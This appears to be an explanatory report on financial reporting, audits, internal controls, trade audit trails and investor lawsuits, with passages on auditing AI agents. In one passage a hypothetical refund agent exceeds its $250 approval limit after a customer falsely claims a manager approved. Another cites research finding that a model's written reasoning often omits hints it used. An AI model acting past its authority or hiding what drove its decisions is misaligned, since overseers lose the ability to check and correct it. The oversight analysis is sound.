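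FASB agreed with the SEC staff's recommendations in 2004, but warned that attitudes might take several years or more to change. It noted that companies were still requesting exceptions, according to Accounting Today's *FASB considers next move to principles-based acc'ting*. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, had made a similar point in Accounting Today's *SEC weighs in for principles*, saying that nine in ten people favour principles until someone asks them to give up their own choice of method for valuing stock.

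A law on AI-driven lending would run into both problems. Suppose it treated a loan decision as automated if a person spent less than 30 seconds reviewing it. A lender could tell its staff to keep every file open for 31 seconds. If the law instead covered decisions in which AI had "the main influence", an inspector would have to argue over that phrase with a company that knew far more about its own system. The 2019 lease standard suggests a better approach, which is to make less depend on which side of the line a decision falls. The lender could report how many decisions its staff reviewed for under ten seconds, for ten seconds to a minute, and for longer, with the refusal rate for each group. AI laws that set a threshold based on the amount of computation have the same weakness as the 30-second rule.

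### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Technology companies are now financing data centres through entities that they do not consolidate. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a vehicle that borrows to build the data centre, and the technology company takes a minority stake and rents the building.

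The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 per cent of the venture, and that Meta would own the other 20 per cent and manage the construction and the property. The company through which Blue Owl's funds hold their share sold $27.3 billion of bonds maturing in about 24 years. Meta recorded an investment of only $2.37 billion, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026).

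Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Lenders accepted this because Meta promised a capped payment if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

Under FASB's 2009 test, Meta must consolidate the venture if it is the "primary beneficiary". That means it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance and a share of the losses or gains that could be significant. The guarantee and the 20 per cent stake make it hard to deny a significant share, so the answer depends on whether Meta has that power. Meta says it is not the primary beneficiary. That is plausible if the main risk is whether the venture can find another tenant or buyer for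 the campus, because Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, but Meta's position looks weaker if building and running the campus matter most.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a "critical audit matter", one of the hardest judgements in the audit (Slashdot, *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, quoting the Wall Street Journal). EY called the decision "especially challenging" to audit because it took judgement to identify the activities that mattered most (Hills, in the same article). deepquarry's *Beyond the hype* rightly objects to reading this as an accusation, since auditing standards do not link critical audit matters with questionable accounting. Investors did, however, learn which judgement kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. EY's American firm also audited Lehman, whose investors had no such notice of Repo 105.

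Critics think the accounts understate the risk. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) argues that the industry has forgotten a lesson of the 2008 crisis. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the BIS described such arrangements as "shadow borrowing" because they are economically similar to debt. A study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the off-balance-sheet obligations of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.65 trillion, more than the debt they report. Stanciuc's *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (2026) compares the method to Enron's but notes that it is legal.

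Comparing Hyperion with Enron goes too far. Chewco had no real outside investor, while Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders have put in billions of dollars, and Meta has published the main terms. Totals like the $1.65 trillion also include more than borrowed money. Huxiu counts $831 billion of leases that the five companies have signed but not yet recorded, as well as promises to buy equipment and construct buildings. Many of those leases will go on the balance sheet when they begin. Huxiu also quotes people in the industry who consider the risk manageable, because data-centre debt is small relative to the economy and American banks are better regulated than in 2008.

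The stronger objection is to the assumptions behind Meta's figures. To keep its recorded lease debt small, Meta must judge that it is not reasonably certain to stay beyond four years, and that it will probably not owe much under the guarantee if it leaves. Both can be true as long as another tenant would pay well for the campus. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Meta would have to keep renting a campus it no longer needed or pay to leave, and the obligation would appear in its accounts too late to warn investors. FASB's principle does not prevent this, because Meta still consolidates either the whole venture or none of it. A small change in one judgement can therefore decide whether $27.3 billion appears in its accounts, much as $10,000 a year once decided whether a company reported a $9 million lease.

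## Records and internal controls

To test a judgement like Meta's, an auditor needs documents that the company wrote when it made the decision. Auditors usually examine a sample of transactions months after they happen. For a payment of $50,000, an auditor might look for the order, the delivery note, the invoice and a manager's approval, and compare them with the bank's record. This check is useful because the employees who produced those documents did not know which payments an auditor would pick. If they could write the documents after the auditor had picked, they could make any payment look proper.

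Companies also need internal controls, the procedures that keep records accurate and transactions authorised. One common control bars the employee who approves new suppliers from paying them.

### The bribes of the 1970s

Watergate investigators discovered in 1973 that several large companies had made illegal donations to President Nixon's re-election campaign. Stanley Sporkin, an SEC lawyer who soon became the agency's head of enforcement, wondered how the companies had recorded the money. His staff found secret funds and false entries. Gulf Oil, for example, had sent more than $10 million through a subsidiary in the Bahamas. The SEC then encouraged companies to investigate themselves and disclose what they found. More than 400 admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many of them to foreign officials, and the total exceeded $300 million.

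That is about $750,000 per company, too little to noticeably affect most large companies' profits. Congress therefore set no minimum amount for the accounting rules in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Act is best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, but its accounting rules apply to every company that reports to the SEC, including those that never trade abroad.

Such a company must keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and fairly "in reasonable detail". Congress explained in 1988 that this means enough detail to satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. A company that pays a $20,000 bribe and records it as a consulting fee breaks the rule, even though its total costs and profit are correct. In a civil case, the SEC does not have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

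The company's controls must also give reasonable assurance of four things:

- Employees carry out transactions only as managers have authorised.
- The company records transactions well enough to prepare its accounts under GAAP and keep track of its assets.
- Only authorised people have access to the assets.
- Someone regularly compares the recorded assets with the real ones.

The Act lets each company choose its own procedures. In 1979 the SEC proposed requiring managers to tell investors whether those procedures worked, but it withdrew the proposal a year later. Congress imposed that requirement on public companies only after Enron collapsed.

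### Sections 302 and 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must confirm that they have read it, know of no material falsehood in it and have evaluated the company's controls. They must also confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in those controls and any fraud involving managers. These certifications make it harder for a chief executive to deny responsibility for the accounts.

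Section 404 requires managers to publish a yearly assessment of the controls over financial reporting, and the auditor of a larger company to give a separate opinion on them. Managers cannot call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. Suppose one employee can both add suppliers and pay them, and nobody reviews the payments. The company may have a material weakness even if the employee has never stolen anything and the accounts are correct.

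Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares do not need the auditor's opinion on controls. Since 2020, most companies with less than $700 million of such shares and under $100 million of revenue have also been exempt. Many start-ups are exempt for up to five years after listing. A newly listed company of any size can leave the managers' assessment out of its first annual report, so Anthropic does not have to publish one until its report for 2027. Under the SEC's proposal of May 2026, it could apparently wait about five years before getting the auditor's opinion.

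Peter Iliev measured the cost in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) by comparing companies just above the $75 million line with those just below it, which could delay compliance. Section 404 nearly doubled audit fees for the companies above the line. Their managers also reported profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance Section 404 lowered the market value of small companies. Costs fell after regulators simplified the audit in 2007. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies that needed the auditor's opinion had spent an average of $2.87 million a year on Section 404 before the change and $2.33 million after it.

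John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that the research could not firmly attribute the improvement to the Act or settle whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs. In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that some exempt companies lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to report and fix weak controls. The second estimate depends on more assumptions than the first, but it suggests that the exemption cost more than it saved.

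### Five minutes of trading, five months of reconstruction

Automated trading is the nearest precedent for machine-run operations, because programs at many firms react to one another faster than anyone can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 5 per cent in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60 per cent, and some that had cost $30 or more traded at a penny. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained that an institution had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion in an already nervous market.

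The CFTC and the SEC published preliminary findings twelve days after the flash crash of 6 May 2010 but could not yet identify the cause. They published their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC described the difficulties of the analysis in the Federal Register (2012). Its economists needed the order books, the lists of waiting offers to buy and sell, for thousands of shares. Each exchange kept records in its own way, and the staff could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. Another system recorded customers' names, but only for completed trades, and usually with the date but not the time. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

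### The Consolidated Audit Trail

An official told Markets Media that the SEC had largely prepared a remedy before the crash. On 11 July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of orders called the Consolidated Audit Trail (SEC, 2012). They did not finish it until July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* notes that they must synchronise their clocks and record times to the millisecond or finer. The audit trail's operator then links the reports into a history of each order. Because one firm reports sending an order and another reports receiving it, a missing report leaves the other without a match, much as a missing entry unbalances a company's books. In FINRA's earlier system, about 0.5 per cent of each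 day's events had no match, and neither firm had to correct them.

The database is a limited model of legibility. Only regulators can search it, and they cannot use it to stop a crash under way because firms do not have to report until the next morning.

The consolidated audit trail also cost far more than planned. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC compares its 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. The original plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, but 154 trillion events arrived in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million events, so volume explains much of the overrun.

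Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. An appeals court struck down one funding model in 2025 (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025). The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026, and the industry challenged that one in court too. Critics also say the government should not hold a record of every investor's trades. The American Securities Association called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The SEC gradually dropped its requirements to collect personal details, ending the last of them in January 2026. The database now identifies each customer by a code, and a regulator who needs the name must ask the broker.

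On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database and paying for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that they would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. The change would settle the dispute over fees, but it would let Congress weaken the database by cutting its budget. FASB's compulsory fee was meant to prevent this kind of pressure.

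### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automatic checks can stop a faulty program's orders before they reach an exchange, which a record available only the next morning cannot do. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run these checks. The broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

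Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was subject to this rule when its trading software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated old code that no longer kept track of how many shares it had bought or sold. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

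Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had also set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any software that could stop trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

### What an AI agent should leave behind

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle complaints. The agent may refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, but an employee must approve any refund above $250. On 3 March the agent refunds $400 for a coffee machine. The retailer's books show the refund and the bank confirms it, so the accounts are correct. To find out whether the refund was proper, an outsider needs more:

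| Record | Contents in this case |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Agent 17, the exact version of its model, and the manager responsible for it |
| Instruction | The refund policy as it stood on 3 March |
| Data used | The customer's message and photograph, and a delivery date of 10 January |
| Action | $400 sent to the customer's card at 14:02:07, with the bank's reference |
| Approval | No entry |

The delivery date shows that the refund came 22 days too late, and the empty approval record shows that no employee approved it. The $250 limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, so it was no more effective than Knight's $2 million limit. The outsider can check the delivery with the courier and the payment with the bank, which matters because the retailer could have altered its own log. The outsider also finds a false claim in the customer's message that a manager had already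 approved the refund.

The EU AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as judging creditworthiness, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. Six months is also short for an audit, because a company could delete the log of a January decision in July, long before the auditor examined that year's accounts.

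The United States has no general law on logging what AI agents do, though some industries have older rules on records. Brokers must keep all communications about their "business as such", and the SEC's rule has used that phrase since 1961 without defining it. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* reports more than $1.1 billion in penalties since 2022 on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent outside approved channels. It is unclear whether the rule covers messages between a broker's AI agents, and the SEC now plans to loosen its record-keeping rules.

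Researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues recommend activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that tell others which agent they are dealing with. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose digital credentials that show whom an agent acts for and what it may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. The customer digitally signs the instruction, so the bank can see that an agent exceeded its authority if it pays $900 for a flight after being told to spend at most $500.

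Even a complete log would not reliably show why the agent paid for the coffee machine, because the agent's written explanation may leave out what influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

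The outsider could learn more by giving the same model the same case 100 times with the sentence about the manager and 100 times without it. If the agent paid 90 times with the sentence and 5 times without, the sentence very likely caused the difference. But the retailer probably rents the model from a developer, and by the time anyone asks, the developer may have withdrawn that version.

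## The outside audit

A company writes its own records and runs its own controls, so investors need somebody else to check both. American law gives the job to an independent accounting firm, which the company chooses and pays.

### What an auditor does

The audit team first decides how large an error would matter. It then works out where an error of that size could hide, such as in sales booked on the last day of the year, and concentrates on those places. Besides tracing a sample of entries back to invoices and delivery notes, the team does several other things:

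- It tests controls, for instance by checking whether a second employee really approved the payments.
- It writes to banks and customers and asks them to confirm what they hold or owe. They must reply directly to the auditor, because the company could alter a letter that passed through its hands.
- It attends the yearly stock count and recounts some of the goods.
- It compares figures that should move together, such as a company's debt and the interest it pays.

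Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds no errors. If 5 per cent of the invoices were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. The auditor can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent are wrong. But if the company had forged only one invoice, the sample would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including it, so auditors usually examine the largest items individually.

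The audit ends with the auditor's opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor considers the accounts fair in all material respects under GAAP. If the auditor disagrees with the accounts or cannot get enough evidence, the auditor must explain this in the opinion, and the SEC will generally not accept the filing. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence, and it does not cover whether the company is well run.

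### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their tests with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

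Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts the inherent risk for a retailer's stock at 80 per cent. The sample sizes below assume that a material error would affect 5 per cent of the items, and that the auditor approves the stock figure only if the sample contains no error.

| Retailer's controls | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Items to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
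| Good | 20% | 31% | 23 |
| Weak | 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| None | 100% | 6.25% | 55 |

These figures are less precise than they look, because inherent risk and control risk are judgements. An auditor who put inherent risk at 60 per cent could test 18 items at the well-controlled retailer instead of 23, and nobody could prove the lower figure wrong. The formula also multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but a dishonest chief executive can raise all of them at once by inventing sales, overriding the controls and forging the documents the auditor will ask for.

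### How the audit got its force

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of more than $1 million. Touche supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. But Stern was insolvent. Its ledger included about $700,000 of invented sales, and the invoices behind them lacked order and shipping numbers. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the balance sheet and lost the money it lent Stern.

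In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that an auditor who was merely careless did not owe damages to outsiders like Ultramares. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Outsiders could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud from an audit so poor that the auditor had no real basis for believing the accounts. In 1933 Congress went further for new securities by letting buyers recover damages from an accountant who had certified false figures in a registration statement, unless the accountant could show a reasonable investigation.

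Senators discussed whether government employees should do the audits. Arthur Carter, head of the New York accountants' society, wanted his own profession to do them. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress chose private firms. This spared the government the cost of a large new staff, but it made the auditors depend on the companies they checked.

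Five years later, a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins showed how little even an honest auditor had to check. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler, and three of his brothers helped him under false names. They invented a trade in crude drugs, with forged orders, shipping papers and Canadian warehouses. The 1937 accounts listed $87 million of assets, but roughly $10 million of inventory and $9 million of customer debts were fictitious. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for over a decade. It examined the forged papers but never visited the warehouses or wrote to the customers, since normal practice did not require either.

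The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, became suspicious because the drug business reported good profits but never produced any cash. The fraud became public in December 1938, and Musica shot himself. Within months the accountants' institute made it standard practice for auditors to attend stock counts and confirm debts with customers. Both tests produce evidence that a company cannot easily forge by itself.

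### When the client pays

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in *Gatekeepers* (1986) that the law can rely on an outside professional to block misconduct only if the professional can stop it by refusing to cooperate and the wrongdoer cannot find someone more obliging. Auditors meet the first condition because an issuer needs their opinion for its annual report, but a company that dislikes its auditor's answers can look for another firm.

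John Coffee, another legal scholar, described the usual reason to trust auditors anyway, which is that a firm with thousands of clients would be foolish to ruin its reputation with all of them to please one. Arthur Andersen, the firm that the banks had once sent into Insull's companies, seemed to fit this description. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

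The incentives were different for David Duncan, the partner in charge in Houston, who owed his position to this one client. According to notes of a February 2001 meeting, Andersen's partners thought Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. So the partner who makes the decision can have good reason to give way even when the firm's reputation is worth far more than any client. Coffee also argued that auditors had less to fear in the 1990s because Congress and the courts had made them harder to sue. Over the same period, they were earning more from consulting.

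Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

### The remedies of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act attacked the conflict of interest in several ways:

- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies and to write the standards for their audits. The SEC appoints its five members, and listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee.
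- It barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, designing financial systems and valuing assets. They can still give tax advice if the client's directors approve.
- It made the lead partner hand over each audit after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely.
- It gave the power to hire, pay and supervise the auditor to an audit committee of independent directors, so that managers no longer choose who checks their figures.

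The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker than Andersen's story suggests. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later corrected their accounts with similar ones that did not. It found no consistent link between fees for designing financial systems and corrections, and companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections. This fits Duncan's case, since a partner can depend on a client for audit fees alone.

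### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the team. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency if the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The client's accounts may still be right, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

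The share of inspected audits with such a deficiency has fallen sharply at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC):

| Year of inspection | Big Four | EY alone | All inspected firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 26% | 37% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% | Not yet published |

The figures for all firms are the PCAOB's own estimates. Smaller firms do much worse. Inspectors found faults in about half of the 2024 audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). In the 2025 inspections, the fault rate was 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026).

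George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a deficiency rate of 14 to 17 per cent. EY went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64, and he puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. The final reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, and EY's came last. Kramer suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, though he admits that this is speculation. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and the law keeps the draft reports secret.

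His odds assume that inspectors draw audits at random each year, which they do not. The profession's own lobby, the Center for Audit Quality, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable from year to year. An easier selection of audits could therefore explain part of the fall. The PCAOB published a study of the smaller improvement in 2024 but has offered no such explanation for the larger one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits or the inspections changed.

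Firms have also gamed the inspections. KPMG hired PCAOB employees who passed it secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its partners improved those files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Research suggests that inspection has still done some good. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, compares companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. Daniel Aobdia found in a 2018 study that auditors put more work into an audit after inspectors had criticised it, and into other audits too. Neither result shows that inspections prevent large frauds, which are too rare for this kind of test.

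### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. Wirecard joined Germany's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly held by a trustee at two banks in the Philippines, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Price Waterhouse had made much the same mistake at McKesson & Robbins, but the profession had no rule against it in 1938. Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. A known audit test offers little protection if the auditor can skip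 it and nobody reviews the audit file until after the losses.

### The Gujarat trial

It is hard to measure how much the client's power over the auditor distorts audits, because outsiders rarely learn the true figures. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by studying audits of factory smoke and waste water, which a second person can measure again.

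Starting in 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state's pollution board. The board could strike off auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

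The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the board changed several things together:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, typically within about ten days.
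4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants under the old system were within the legal limit for dust from boilers, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. Repeat measurements found only 41 per cent within the limit and 19 per cent in that band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

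The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen the firm. Better auditors joining the trial therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The likely reason is that accurate audits changed what a plant did only if it expected the board to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than a tenth of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of those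 at over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. Gujarat extended the approach to the whole state in 2015, using software to pick the auditor. 3ie (2019), a group that funded the research, records that the state also adopted a predetermined fee.

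The trial casts doubt on a popular remedy for weak company audits, which is to make companies change their audit firm regularly. Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to require this in 2002, and the European Union now generally requires a change after ten years. Gujarat had a stricter rule, but its audits were still largely worthless because each new auditor also needed to please the plant.

Random assignment would be harder to apply to company accounts. A new auditor needs a long time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Also, no one can check a judgement, such as Meta's view of who controls Hyperion, by taking a second measurement.

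Loan decisions are like factory emissions in that competent auditors can usually be expected to agree about them. Two reviewers with the same file should usually reach the same conclusion on whether an applicant met the lender's published criteria. A regulator could assign auditors at random to lenders that use AI agents, pay them from a levy on all lenders, and have a second firm recheck a fifth of the files. The auditors should review decisions the lender has already made, because a lender that expected a test could switch to a more careful model. In Gujarat, auditors booked their visits in advance, which gave plants the chance to run their filters for the day.

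### The PCAOB in December 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped the PCAOB's funding and moved its work to the SEC. In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this was a change of policy and would need 60 votes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The provision did not become law.

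The SEC has since remade the board by other means. Canadian Accountant reported that the chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then replaced all but one of the members and chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* lists them all). The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the chair's pay was cut by 52 per cent. Atkins presented the cuts as fiscal discipline, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still confirm.

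The PCAOB still inspects audit firms, but in May it was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns.

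In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units, one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). In its plan for 2026 to 2030, it promises to find faulty audits faster and to aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Starting with the worst cases makes sense with less money. But EY's failure to question the bank in Singapore caused no demonstrable damage for years, and by the time it did, Wirecard's shareholders had lost almost everything.

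## Lawsuits by investors

Investors who lose money on a false statement can sue without waiting for the PCAOB or the SEC to act. They rely mainly on Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers almost anything else a company tells the market.

### False registration statements

*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, the U.S. Code's text of Section 11, lets a buyer sue if the registration statement, on the day it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include. The buyer can sue the issuer, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, the underwriters and any expert, such as an auditor, for the part that expert certified.

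The issuer has almost no defence except to show that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else made the shares fall. An honest mistake does not excuse it. The other defendants can escape liability by proving diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Directors and bankers can usually rely on the audited accounts unless they had reason to doubt them.

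*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) showed how much work diligence takes. BarChris built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. Its registration statement understated the debts it might have to cover and omitted that customers were falling behind on their payments. Every defendant failed to prove diligence for at least part of the statement. The bankers had asked good questions but had not checked the answers against the company's contracts. The auditor's senior accountant, on his first job in that role, spent 20½ hours on the final review and also accepted the managers' answers without checking them. The judge added that a director who signs is liable whether or not he read the document or understood it. By that reasoning, a director who signs could not escape liability by arguing that the company's AI systems were too complicated to understand.

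Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on 18 November, for 980 million shares at $83 each. If a material falsehood in the statement came to light and caused the shares to fall to $63, buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or $19.6 billion in all, even if nobody at Anthropic had known about it. But each buyer must show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Once employees and early investors start selling their unregistered shares on the same exchange, later buyers usually cannot tell which kind they bought.

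### Misleading the market

The SEC adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act. The rule does not mention private lawsuits, but judges have allowed them since 1946. The rule covers press releases, interviews and calls with analysts as well as formal filings. Investors have to prove more than under Section 11, including scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
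| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with trading in the securities |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the issuer | Investor must prove scienter |
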